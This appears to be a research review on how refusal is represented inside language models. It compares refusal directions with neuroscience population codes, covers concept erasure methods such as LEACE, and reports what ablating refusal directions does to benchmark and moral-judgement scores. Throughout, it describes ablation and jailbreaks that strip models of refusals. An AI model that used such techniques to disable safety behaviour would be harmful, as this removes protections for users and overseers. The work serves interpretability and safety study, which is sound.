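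Sparse activity in this sense still involves many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if most neurons have a single function, a large model's response to a prompt is distributed over hundreds of thousands of them. The post also reports that, in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model routes tokens to experts. The post does not test the 90 per cent claim.

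Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a conclusion similar to Cammarata's by examining what neurons add to the residual stream. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel.

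But a neuroscientist whose experiment varied computer security and religion would say that this neuron has mixed selectivity, because it responds to both. Neuroscientists usually classify neurons by what activates them, while Shone and Dunlap classify them by what they contribute. An MLP neuron always writes along the same vector, so its output can be simple no matter how varied its inputs are. Their result therefore does not rule out widespread mixed selectivity in the neuroscientific sense.

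The choice of measure matters in other studies too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) instead scores a neuron as selective if its output strongly affects a few words in the vocabulary and hardly affects the rest. By this measure, Rosetta neurons, which have counterparts in other models, become more selective as models grow, but the other neurons' scores stay close to zero. These other neurons could still have a single function, such as tracking sentence structure, that doesn't favour particular words.

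Neither Cammarata's essay nor Shone and Dunlap's post is about refusal, but a second post by Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), comes somewhat closer. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches did but worse than trained classifiers, and they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. However, a neuron that detects harmful text may have little to do with whether the model refuses.

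The features that matter for refusal might also be groups of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) decomposes MLP activations into sums of a few groups of neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, steering with these groups worked better than steering with sparse-autoencoder features or differences in means, and related concepts shared combinations of neurons. If refusals for different reasons also shared some neurons, their directions would overlap without being identical, as researchers observe.

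A direct test would record every MLP neuron on matched prompts that vary in topic and in whether the model refuses, then check each neuron for an interaction, as Dang and colleagues did in monkeys. The prompts would also have to separate refusal from harm. Suppose a neuron responds only to harm, with activation 1 on 100 harmful prompts and 0 on 100 harmless ones, and the model refuses 95 of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Its average activation is 1 on refused prompts and 5/105, or about 0.05, on answered ones, so it would seem to encode refusal almost perfectly. This problem is common in neuroscience. *INTENSE* (2026), a study of neurons in the hippocampus, attributes about 40 per cent of apparent mixed selectivity to correlations between the recorded behaviours.

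### What the measures show in another task

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied cross-condition generalisation and the parallelism score to Llama and Qwen models. The study shows what values these measures can take for a useful variable in a language model, though it does not concern refusal.

The models played a text version of a task that other researchers had given to people while recording from the hippocampus. On each trial, the model saw one of four invented words and chose left or right. A correct answer earned 5 or 25 dollars, depending on the word. In a second context, every correct answer was reversed, and the context switched without warning. A player who infers the switch from one mistake can answer the other words correctly before seeing them in the new context, while one who has only memorized the answers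 has to relearn each word.

Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if the model was correct more often than chance on the trial after its first mistake. They then compared the models' activations in sessions with and without inference.

| Measure, averaged over pairs of words | With inference | Without inference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the context | 0.862 | 0.788 |
| Accuracy in reading the context on words left out of training | 0.850 | 0.754 |
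| Parallelism score for the context | 0.495 | 0.407 |
| Parallelism score for the word | 0.966 | 0.954 |

When the model made the inference, the context was easier to decode and generalised better, while the representation of the words hardly changed. The table also shows that a variable can generalise well even if it shifts the activations in directions that are not very parallel. The directions for context had an average cosine of only about 0.5, yet a classifier trained on some words was 85 per cent accurate on others. A single classifier could therefore work for most topics even if the cosines between their refusal directions were 0.5.

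Two further experiments suggest that the geometry affects behaviour. Training the models on sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent, and the context's parallelism score rose from 0.481 to 0.638. Training them only to make the shifts for each variable more parallel raised the share to 43.2 per cent. The second result is more informative because that training did not reward correct predictions of the sequence. However, calculating the shifts required context labels, so the training may also have taught the models to recognize contexts.

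### How training could make refusal parallel across topics

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyse why training makes a variable's shifts parallel, and why it often stops short of making them perfectly so. Take two variables with two values each, such as refusal (refused or answered) and topic (weapons or fraud). Let S be the part of the refusal shift that is the same for both topics, and D the part that has opposite signs for the two topics. The refusal shift is then S + D for weapons and S − D for fraud. If S and D are perpendicular, the cosine between the two shifts is

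α = (|S|² − |D|²) / (|S|² + |D|²) = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |D|² / |S|²

D is the interaction between the variables, so ν measures how much the population mixes them nonlinearly compared with how consistently it represents refusal.

Son and colleagues' groups of four matched prompts have this structure, except that the reason for refusing (safety or lack of knowledge) replaces the topic. If the two shifts are equally long, their cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 correspond to ν between 0.18 and 0.12. The interaction would then be 34 to 42 per cent as long as the shared part, which is clearly shorter but still long enough to measure. The interaction also includes whatever distinguishes an invasion of privacy from an unanswerable question, so some of it may not concern refusal.

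In a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that the cosine approaches a fixed value as training continues:

α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

Here νx is the ratio for the inputs and νy is the ratio for the outputs the network learns to produce. If the network must refuse in the same way on every topic, νy is zero and the shifts become parallel, however differently harm appears in the input across topics. If refusals mention the reason, so that νy is 0.04, and νx is 1, the cosine settles at 0.67. With nine hidden layers instead of one, the cosine would reach about 0.90 in the last hidden layer, because the geometry of deeper layers is closer to that of the output.

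This could explain why refusal directions for different reasons are related but not identical. Chat models learn refusals that open with similar phrases and then give different reasons, so training would favour a large shared part and a smaller interaction. It would also fit Son and colleagues' observation that the difference between reasons became sharp only in the last layers, where the model's next word is determined. But the theory describes much simpler networks that start from random weights, while chat training starts from a model that already represents a great deal about harm.

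Yang and colleagues show that parallelism depends less on the outputs and more on the inputs in nonlinear networks whose neurons output zero for any negative input, as with the common ReLU function. This suggests that training a model to refuse all harmful requests in the same way might not make the code parallel if weapons requests and fraud requests are very different inputs.

They also prove that, in very wide networks, two common nonlinear functions never make a variable more parallel and usually make it less so. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B with 18 contrasts, such as English versus Spanish words. Removing the nonlinear function from one MLP made all 18 more parallel and improved or preserved a classifier's generalisation for 17, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

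Comparing refusal studies with brain recordings is complicated because they measure different stages of computation. A brain neuron's firing rate is its output after a nonlinear response, whereas refusal studies mostly measure the residual stream, which provides the input to the next layer's weighted sums. A code may therefore look somewhat more linear in a refusal study than in recordings of the same model's neurons.

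### Is refusal nonlinear?

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argued in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is nonlinear, based on six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families. They recorded activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then reduced them to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which is linear, and with t-SNE and UMAP, which are nonlinear and designed to keep neighbouring points together.

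Hildebrandt and colleagues then scored how well the two kinds of instruction separated into clusters by comparing the average distances within and between the groups. A score of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 means very strong separation. The models' best scores ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 with principal components, from −0.60 to −0.73 with t-SNE, and from −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. The researchers conclude that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional.

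These scores do not support that conclusion, because principal component analysis is the wrong linear method to compare against. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, whatever the cause. Suppose prompts vary widely by topic along several axes, and harmful and harmless prompts differ by a small, consistent amount along another. The leading components would all describe topic, so the two groups would overlap when plotted along them, even though a linear classifier could separate the groups perfectly. UMAP and t-SNE tend to gather similar points into compact clusters, so they can score highly on data that a flat boundary also separates.

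A fair comparison would train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the same activations and test both on new prompts. It would also label prompts by whether the model refused or answered them. Hildebrandt and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions, so their clusters may reflect harm or the style of the two data sets. They also found that harmful instructions formed sub-clusters in one layer of Qwen2 1.5B. These sub-clusters could correspond to topics, in which case a single direction could still separate all of them from harmless instructions.

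A preliminary study of a related behaviour provides better evidence of a nonlinear combination. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance.

Goel and colleagues traced the errors to attention, which a transformer uses to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Attention scores an earlier token by multiplying a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the earlier one, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The score therefore contains terms of the form R × H, where R is the strength of a feature in the query and H is the strength of a feature in the key. They found that refusal features in the query and harm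 features in the key interacted to lower the score of the correct answer, so the model tended to miss it. This effect requires both features, much as a nonlinear neuron that computes ab responds only when both a and b are present.

Even so, steering against one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. If an effect depends on the product of two factors, removing either one removes the effect. A single direction can therefore control a nonlinear computation, and successfully ablating that direction is not evidence against the nonlinear claim. The model in this study withheld a correct answer instead of declining openly, so ordinary refusals may work differently.

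An experiment could look for nonlinear combinations by using requests that are harmful only when they conflict with their context. For example, a company might explain that a court has ordered it either to delete or to preserve customer records, then ask for help deleting or keeping them. Helping is harmful when the request contradicts the order. This is an XOR rule, so no weighted sum of "asks to delete" and "ordered to delete" can identify the harmful cases, and a model that refuses correctly must combine the two nonlinearly somewhere. If a later layer represented the contradiction along the usual refusal direction, the result would be linearly encoded even though the computation was nonlinear.

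### How refusal scores on each criterion

The table compares refusal with five properties that neuroscientists use to describe population codes. Only some of them have direct measurements.

| Property | Evidence for refusal | How directly measured |
|---|---|---|
| One direction can read it | Strong for harmful against harmless prompts, mixed for refused against answered prompts | Directly |
| Parallel across topics | Moderately to strongly parallel across two reasons when prompts are matched | Across reasons, but not across topics alone |
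| Generalises to unseen topics | Classifiers transfer between reasons in one direction much better than in the other | Across reasons, apparently not with whole topics left out |
| Low-dimensional at the decision | The activations as a whole have few effective dimensions | Not for refusal separately |
| Depends on nonlinear combinations | One interaction between harm and refusal features, in a related task | Hardly at all |

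On the first property, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that a linear classifier using the whole activation read the refusal decision in Qwen models with a score of about 0.85, while no single direction in a search scored above 0.73. In another small model, SmolLM2, one direction was enough. Kwon concludes that the decision is multidimensional in Qwen. But a linear classifier computes one weighted sum of the activation, so its weights also define a single direction. The gap therefore shows that the search missed the best direction for reading the decision, and is weak evidence that more than one is needed.

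Refusal classifiers generalise less well between knowledge and safety refusals than Yang and colleagues' theory predicts. If a classifier learns a variable in one condition, its accuracy in another should be roughly Φ(zα), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Here α is the cosine between the variable's shifts in the two conditions, and z is half the distance between the two groups in the new condition, divided by the noise. Son and colleagues' classifiers were 82 to 86 per cent accurate when trained and tested on safety refusals, which corresponds to a z of about 1. With α between 0.70 and 0.79, a classifier trained on knowledge refusals should then be about 74 to 80 per cent accurate on safety refusals, but the actual accuracy was 58 to 63 per cent. For classifiers trained on safety refusals and tested on knowledge refusals, the formula predicts about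 89 to 92 per cent, and the actual accuracy was 80 to 86 per cent.

The angle between the two directions therefore explains only part of the loss. The formula assumes that the classifier's threshold is reset to the midpoint of the new condition. If knowledge prompts and safety prompts differ in their average position along the refusal direction, a threshold learned on one will be wrong for the other, even if the direction transfers. The trained classifiers may also have used different directions from the averaged ones used to compute the cosines. Retesting each classifier with an adjusted threshold would show whether a poor transfer score reflects a different code for refusal or only a different baseline.

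The low participation ratios at the decision token do not isolate refusal. A more direct test would be to calculate the refusal shift for each of many matched topics, then take the participation ratio of those shifts. It would be one if all the shifts were parallel, and would equal the number of topics if the shifts were perpendicular and equally long. Wang and colleagues found that one dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in two models, which suggests a value nearer to one, although controlling refusal may take fewer dimensions than fully describing the activity.

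On present evidence, refusal looks more like the "same or different" signal in Viswanathan and colleagues' monkeys than like the high-dimensional code that Rigotti and colleagues found. The monkeys' signal came from a nonlinear comparison but generalised to new numbers. Refusal likewise depends on complicated combinations of words, and a large part of the refusal signal is shared between requests that the model declines for different reasons. The resemblance is incomplete because refusal also has a sizeable component specific to the reason, and no one appears to have shown how individual MLP neurons combine refusal with topic.

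## What does overlap between features predict about removing one of them?

The earlier calculation of side effects showed that ablating a refusal direction r changes the reading of another feature, with unit direction f, by −(f·r)(r·x). Suppose an input activates only that other feature, so that x = s f. If c is the cosine between f and r, then r·x = cs, and ablating r reduces the reading from s to s(1 − c²), which removes a fraction c² of the feature's own signal.

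| Cosine c | Share removed, c² | A pair of directions with about this cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 3% | Harm at the end of the request and refusal taken later, GPT-OSS-20B |
| 0.25 | 6% | Refusing harmful requests and declining questions about the model, Gemma 2 9B |
| 0.50 | 25% | Harm and refusal during written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B |
| 0.71 | 50% | Matched safety and knowledge refusals, Gemma 2 9B |
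| 0.90 | 81% | Hate speech and help with crime, Gemma 2 9B |

Because the cosine is squared, ablating r removes very little signal from features that overlap with it only slightly. The squared cosines between r and any set of mutually perpendicular features add up to at most 1, so ablating one direction can remove a quarter of the signal from at most four such features. Ablating several perpendicular directions removes a fraction of each feature's signal equal to the sum of its squared cosines with those directions, so the possible damage grows with the number of directions.

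Ablating refusal can also change another feature's reading by removing interference, which does no damage to that feature. Suppose both features are present, with x = f + R r. The reading is 1 + cR before ablation and 1 − c² after it. With c = 0.5 and R = 2, it falls from 2 to 0.75. Of that 1.25 drop, 0.25 is a loss of the feature's own signal and 1 is interference that refusal had added. An experimenter who looks only at how far harm or topic readings move on refused prompts may therefore overestimate what the model has lost.

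### Where the calculation breaks down

The c² rule assumes that the model reads a feature along the direction in which the feature appears. In the earlier network with n1 = R + T and n2 = T, refusal points along (1, 0) and topic along (1, 1). Their cosine is 0.71, so the rule predicts that ablating refusal halves the topic signal. But a later layer that reads topic from n2 alone would still get the full signal. The loss depends on the angle between r and the readout direction, whereas most published cosines for refusal compare two differences in means.

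Cosines can differ even between models that behave identically. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under standard assumptions, if two models give the same output scores for every input, their final-layer activations differ only by an affine change of coordinates. Such a change can stretch or shear the space, which alters angles, so refusal and topic could be perpendicular in one model and have a cosine of 0.9 in the other. If the first model's topic readout ignores refusal, the second model's must too. Ablating refusal would then leave the topic output of both models unchanged, although the rule predicts an 81 per cent loss in the second. The rule is a reasonable default when nobody knows the readout, but the actual loss can be larger or smaller than it predicts.

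Overlap can also fail to predict effects that arise in later layers. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs max(0, r·x + f·x − 1), where r and f are perpendicular and each has strength 1. Ablating r reduces the neuron's output from 1 to 0, so everything that depends on the neuron is lost even though the cosine between r and f is zero. Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions can interact, and this is one way they can do so. Transformers also rescale each activation before it enters a layer. If ablation shortens an activation by 10 per cent, rescaling makes every remaining feature about 11 per cent stronger.

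The share of refusals lost can also differ from the share of the signal lost. Joad and colleagues' core safety direction had cosines of 0.13 to 0.31 with four non-safety directions in Gemma, which predicts a loss of 2 to 10 per cent of the signal, but ablating a safety direction stopped more than half of the refusals in those four categories. Many of those requests may have been so close to the threshold for refusal that a small loss was enough. Alternatively, the cosines may understate the overlap because they came from unmatched prompts. The cosine of 0.71 from matched prompts predicts a loss of half the signal.

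### Removing everything a linear classifier could use

Ablation deletes one component of an activation, but the variable of interest may still be readable from the rest. Concept erasure has the stricter goal of editing activations so that the variable is no longer readable. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues solve the linear version exactly. After their edit, no linear classifier can predict the variable better than always making the same guess.

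Erasure in this sense succeeds if and only if the classes have equal average activations. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activation's components, and the average of that sum over a class depends only on the class mean. If the means are equal, every weighted sum has the same average in both classes, so using it doesn't lower the classifier's error under any of the usual (convex) measures. If the means differ, some weighted sum does lower the error.

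For two classes, the LEACE edit is

x′ = x − d (w·(x − m))

where d is the difference in class means, m is the overall mean, and w is the direction that best reads the class, scaled so that w·d = 1. The edit shifts activations along the difference in means, but the size of the shift depends on the reading direction. Among all affine edits that equalize the means, it has the smallest mean squared change, even if one counts changes in some coordinates more heavily than others.

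Ablating the exact difference in means also equalizes the class means, so it achieves linear erasure, at least at the layer and token where the experimenter estimated the difference and on the same prompts. But it can remove more than LEACE does. In the network with n1 = R + T and n2 = T, suppose refusal and topic are unrelated. The difference in means is (1, 0), so ablation sets n1 to zero and deletes the topic from that unit along with refusal. LEACE computes refusal as n1 − n2, which equals R, and subtracts only that from n1, so both units still carry the topic.

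An edit at one layer shifts the activations in later ones, so Belrose and colleagues erase a variable from a language model layer by layer. Erasing one variable can have little effect on predicting another. When they erased gender from a model's representations of short biographies, accuracy in predicting each person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

### When refusal and topic go together in the data

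Removing a variable does more damage when it is correlated with one worth keeping. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of the refused prompts and 5 per cent of the answered ones concerned weapons, so the difference in means was r + 0.55t. LEACE must therefore equalize the average topic reading between refused and answered prompts, as well as the average refusal reading. The table shows the result if the model refuses half of the prompts.

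| Request | Topic reading before | Topic reading after |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, weapons | 1 | 0.725 |
| Refused, other | 0 | −0.275 |
| Answered, weapons | 1 | 1.275 |
| Answered, other | 0 | 0.275 |

The two most common kinds of request here are refused ones about weapons and answered ones about something else. The edit shrinks the gap between their topic readings from 1 to 0.45, so noise will more often make one look like the other. The topic reading also now depends on refusal, which it did not before the edit. Among weapons requests, it is lower for those the model refused than for those it answered.

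*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that no method can avoid this conflict. Suppose an edit gave refused and answered prompts the same mean within each topic. The overall mean for refused prompts would then be 0.6 times the weapons mean plus 0.4 times the other mean, and for answered prompts the weights would be 0.05 and 0.95. These overall means differ by 0.55 times the difference between the topic means, so they can be equal only if the topic means are also equal, which removes the linear topic signal. Erasing one of two correlated labels overall must therefore either destroy the linear signal of the other label or leave the erased label readable within groups that share the other.

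A test on 19,237 chest X-rays used LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. After LEACE, a classifier for tubes did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, which would normally count as success. But tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) checks for this problem by fitting a separate classifier within each class of the task. These tests used images, but the proof applies to activations of any kind.

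Alternatively, He and colleagues propose equalizing the means within each group instead of overall. In the weapons example, this would remove r but keep the topic, which would still indicate that weapons requests were more likely to be refused. On the X-rays, this method recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE. Estimating a refusal direction from prompts matched for topic has much the same aim.

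Harm is harder to separate from refusal than any single topic is, because the two occur together so often. In the earlier example, where the model refuses 95 per cent of harmful prompts, the difference in means was h + 0.95r, with h for harm and r for refusal. Ablating it takes the harm reading from 1 to about −0.03 on a harmful prompt the model refused, and to 0.47 on one it would have answered anyway. An experimenter who removes refusal this way also removes most of the judgement of harm at that point, so they can't attribute the change in behaviour to refusal alone.

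### What linear erasure misses

Linear erasure fails on the XOR rule, under which z is 1 when exactly one of two features, a and b, is 1. If the activation is (a, b) and all four combinations are equally common, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5). This already meets the condition for linear erasure, so LEACE changes nothing, but the nonlinear readout (a − b)² still gives z exactly. On a synthetic version of this problem, in which the classifier had to detect whether a equals b, Lee and Kondor report a score of 0.501 for a linear classifier and 1.000 for a quadratic one. Similarly, Rigotti and colleagues equalized each neuron's average response across the two tasks in their monkey data, and a decoder could still identify the task.

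Adding a neuron that computes ab makes z linearly readable, which gives LEACE something to remove. By the formula above, LEACE changes the third entry from ab to (a + b)/2 − 1/4. This puts the four points back in a plane and removes the nonlinear mixture. It leaves a and b unchanged, so any later layer that can multiply them can compute z again. This case may be common. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites work by Marks (2024) that found such "exactly one" variables to be linearly readable in many models, and it shows how this can happen in a small network. Reading these variables there takes larger weights than reading a or b.

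Ordinary variables leave nonlinear traces too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports a text benchmark on which a nonlinear classifier recovered a demographic attribute with 88.0 per cent accuracy before LEACE and 84.5 per cent after it. The paper's own method searches for a projection that makes the classes' whole distributions match, not only their means. The best earlier methods tested in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator gradually reshapes the activations until such classifiers do no better than chance. But stronger erasure can backfire. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), every method for removing quadratic traces did so, while LEACE reliably made features harder for a network to learn.

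*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions under which nonlinear erasure removes a concept completely and removes nothing else. The method trains an encoder to produce output that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original activation from that output and the concept's label. If the decoder rebuilds the activation perfectly, the encoder has kept everything except the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of all other content. Small departures from independence did little harm in the paper's simulations, but refusal departs from it much further. If a model always picks its most likely next word, the request fully determines whether it refuses, so an activation from which no method could predict refusal would have to lose part of the request's content.

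### Does more overlap cause more damage?

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the overlap. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia. During part of the training, articles on biology updated only a small set of parameters reserved for them. That part ranged from none of the training in one model to all of it in another. The longer it was, the further apart the models' activations on biology and on other subjects became. The researchers then removed biology from each model using three unlearning methods, which train a model to lose knowledge of a chosen subject.

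For the same loss of biology knowledge, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the most disentangled models under two of the methods. Under the third, it lost 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. Performance fell more on medicine, chemistry and other subjects close to biology than on distant ones. The training procedure may have changed other properties of the models, as the researchers acknowledge, and removing knowledge by retraining differs from ablating a direction. Still, this is good evidence that overlap causes side effects and doesn't just correlate with them.

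Akbari and colleagues also found that the loss of accuracy depends on the model. When they removed gender from biographies, accuracy in predicting professions fell less with representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model than with those from the older, smaller BERT. They suggest that the trade-off reflects dependencies the model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link. This is compatible with He and colleagues' proof, under which an edit can preserve the profession signal as long as some information about gender remains within each profession. The trade-off worsened when the sample used for erasure was skewed, which is a concern for refusal studies that pair harmful prompts from one source with harmless prompts from another.

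*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a similar limit for image generators. Perfectly erasing a concept damages neighbouring concepts by at least κ/L, where κ measures how entangled the concepts are and L is a constant. Results from 13 erasure methods were consistent with this limit.

### Predictions from the four claims about refusal

| Claim | What removal should eliminate | What it should damage | What should remain |
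|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | Refusals of every kind | Almost nothing | Readings of harm, topic and the reason for refusing |
| Several directions or a cone | Some refusals per direction, and all of them once every direction is gone | Little at first, more as the number of directions grows | Control through any direction not yet removed |
| Shared axis with overlap | Most refusals, whatever the reason | Readings of harm and topic, roughly in proportion to c² | The parts specific to each reason, and refusals that depend mainly on them |
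| Nonlinear | Refusals in some contexts | Whatever overlaps with the chosen direction | Refusals in other contexts, even with equal class means |

An experiment could test the single-direction claim against the shared-axis claim by measuring the cosine c between the refusal direction and each of many other features, ablating refusal, and plotting each feature's loss against c². Losses that rise with c² would support the shared-axis claim. If features perpendicular to refusal show losses, that would suggest later layers combine them with refusal. *MANCE* (2026) uses a similar design for face attributes, measuring how each erasure affects the five attributes most correlated with the target and the five least correlated. A check that averages over many unrelated abilities could miss damage to the few features that overlap with refusal.

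After linear erasure, a nonlinear classifier would probably still predict refusal, because the rest of the activation describes the request. This would happen under all four claims, so it would not support the nonlinear claim in particular. The nonlinear claim gains support only if the model still refuses in some contexts after the edit, and if those refusals depend on a particular combination of features rather than on a poor estimate of the direction.

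### Behaviour, information and disposition

Removing a behaviour means that the model stops refusing the prompts in a test. Removing the information behind it means that the edited activations do not help at all in predicting the relevant variable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines this as zero mutual information between the two. Removing a disposition means that the model would not refuse in any context, including untested ones.

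A model can lose a behaviour while keeping the related information in its hidden activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives separate limits for the two. A concept can nearly vanish from the model's output if the final decoding step becomes insensitive to it, but how much of it remains in the hidden activations depends only on the earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern with some jailbreaks, which stopped refusals while the harm signal measured at the end of the instruction stayed high. This is often the better outcome for someone studying refusal, because a model that can no longer recognize harm has changed in more than one way.

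A model can also stop refusing while keeping the disposition to refuse. For example, the ablated Llama-2 7B complied with most harmful requests, but no longer did so when run with its default system prompt. Concept erasure does not solve this problem, because its guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit. He and colleagues calculate that, on new data, the squared difference in means that remains after erasure grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. For Gemma, Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from 64 prompts in a 3,584-dimensional space, so perfect linear erasure on those prompts would be very weak evidence about erasure on any others.

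## What else changed when experimenters suppressed refusal?

The largest measured drop in performance from ablating a refusal direction is on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues gave each model a list of true and false answers to every question and scored it by the share of probability it assigned to the true ones. They scored each model before ablation, after ablating the difference-in-means direction, and after ablating the direction they trained by gradient descent.

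| Model | No ablation | Difference in means ablated | Trained direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Every model's score fell in both cases, but the drop was 40 per cent smaller on average with the trained direction. That reduction ranged from 10 per cent in Qwen2.5 3B to 61 per cent in Qwen2.5 14B.

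### Why did TruthfulQA scores fall?

The refusal direction may overlap with features that the model uses to tell truth from falsehood. Alternatively, ablation could lower the TruthfulQA score without reducing the model's knowledge, because the benchmark may reward the reluctance that ablation removes. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and superstitions, and when models write their own answers, "I have no comment" counts as truthful.

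Multiple-choice scoring removes the simplest version of this problem, because the model writes nothing and so can't decline. But the true answers often reject the question's premise, while the false ones accept it. If ablation makes a model more compliant, probability will still shift towards the false answers.

Ablating the trained direction suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means in every model, but it lowered TruthfulQA scores only roughly half as much in Gemma 2 9B and less than half as much in Qwen2.5 14B. If lost reluctance alone explained the drop, both ablations would have lowered scores by about the same amount. A good part of the drop from ablating the difference in means therefore comes from content in that direction that isn't needed to control refusal.

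Either lost reluctance or overlap with truth features could explain the remaining loss. Scores for each category of question would help distinguish them, because the first should mostly affect questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, while the second should also affect questions on topics such as food or the weather.

Wollschläger and colleagues also varied the strength of their training penalty for changing replies to harmless requests. In Qwen2.5 3B, strengthening the penalty at first reduced the drop in benchmark scores and barely weakened control over refusal. Beyond a certain point, control fell sharply. This trade-off could arise because refusal unavoidably overlaps with other abilities, or because the penalty became strong enough to outweigh the other training goals.

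Scores on three other benchmarks changed much less. After experimenters ablated the difference in means, no model's score changed by more than 2.6 points on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) or GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), and some scores rose. However, MMLU could hardly have revealed any damage to the Gemma models, because they scored only 30.5 and 34.8 before ablation and guessing gives 25.

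### Moral judgement in OLMo and Llama

Reblitz-Richardson tested moral judgment, an ability closer to refusal. Three models judged 48 moral scenarios by choosing between fixed answers, before and after ablation of a refusal direction. The study estimated this direction the same way for each model. The refusal rates in the table come from a separate set of harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Judgement accuracy before | Judgement accuracy after |
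|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.75 | 0.73 or 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.604 |

Reblitz-Richardson gives OLMo's accuracy after ablation as 0.73 in some places and 0.79 in another. With 48 scenarios, OLMo made either one more error than before or two fewer. Llama made seven more errors after ablation. Ablating random directions of the same magnitude left Llama's accuracy at 0.747 on average, and ablating a direction for the assistant's tone of voice left it at 0.75, so Llama's loss is specific to something in its refusal direction.

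This comparison is the most direct evidence that entanglement differs between models, because it measured the answers of OLMo and Llama, which started with the same accuracy on the same scenarios. By contrast, angles between directions depend on a model's coordinates, and Reblitz-Richardson's exchanges of moral content gave different results at different layers. More thorough suppression of refusal can't explain the difference between OLMo and Llama, because Llama kept about half of its refusals while OLMo kept none.

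Reblitz-Richardson proposes that refusal draws on broad moral content in Llama and mainly on perceived harm in OLMo. The direction used in Llama may instead have been a poor estimate of the refusal direction. In the closely related Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues' direction had stopped nearly all refusals. In Llama-3.1, ablation at half strength lowered judgement accuracy by 0.083, while the refusal rate was still 0.90. The direction may therefore contain moral content that refusal doesn't need, much as the difference in means contained content whose removal lowered TruthfulQA scores. But the same pattern could arise if the model refuses whenever the refusal signal is above a threshold, and the signal started well above it. Repeating the test in Llama with a direction trained to have few side effects would help decide between these explanations.

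The sample is also small. The 95 per cent interval for Llama's loss of accuracy runs from 0.06 to 0.25. If OLMo's change is equally uncertain, a rough calculation suggests that the difference between the two models is not quite statistically significant with the figure of 0.73 but clearly significant with 0.79.

After ablation, a classifier could still detect moral content from Llama's activations with perfect accuracy. The model had apparently not lost the information, although perfect scores before and after ablation could hide a partial loss. Ablation may have changed how Llama used the information, or made it more likely to approve of conduct regardless. If it became more likely to approve, most of the new errors would be approvals of bad conduct.

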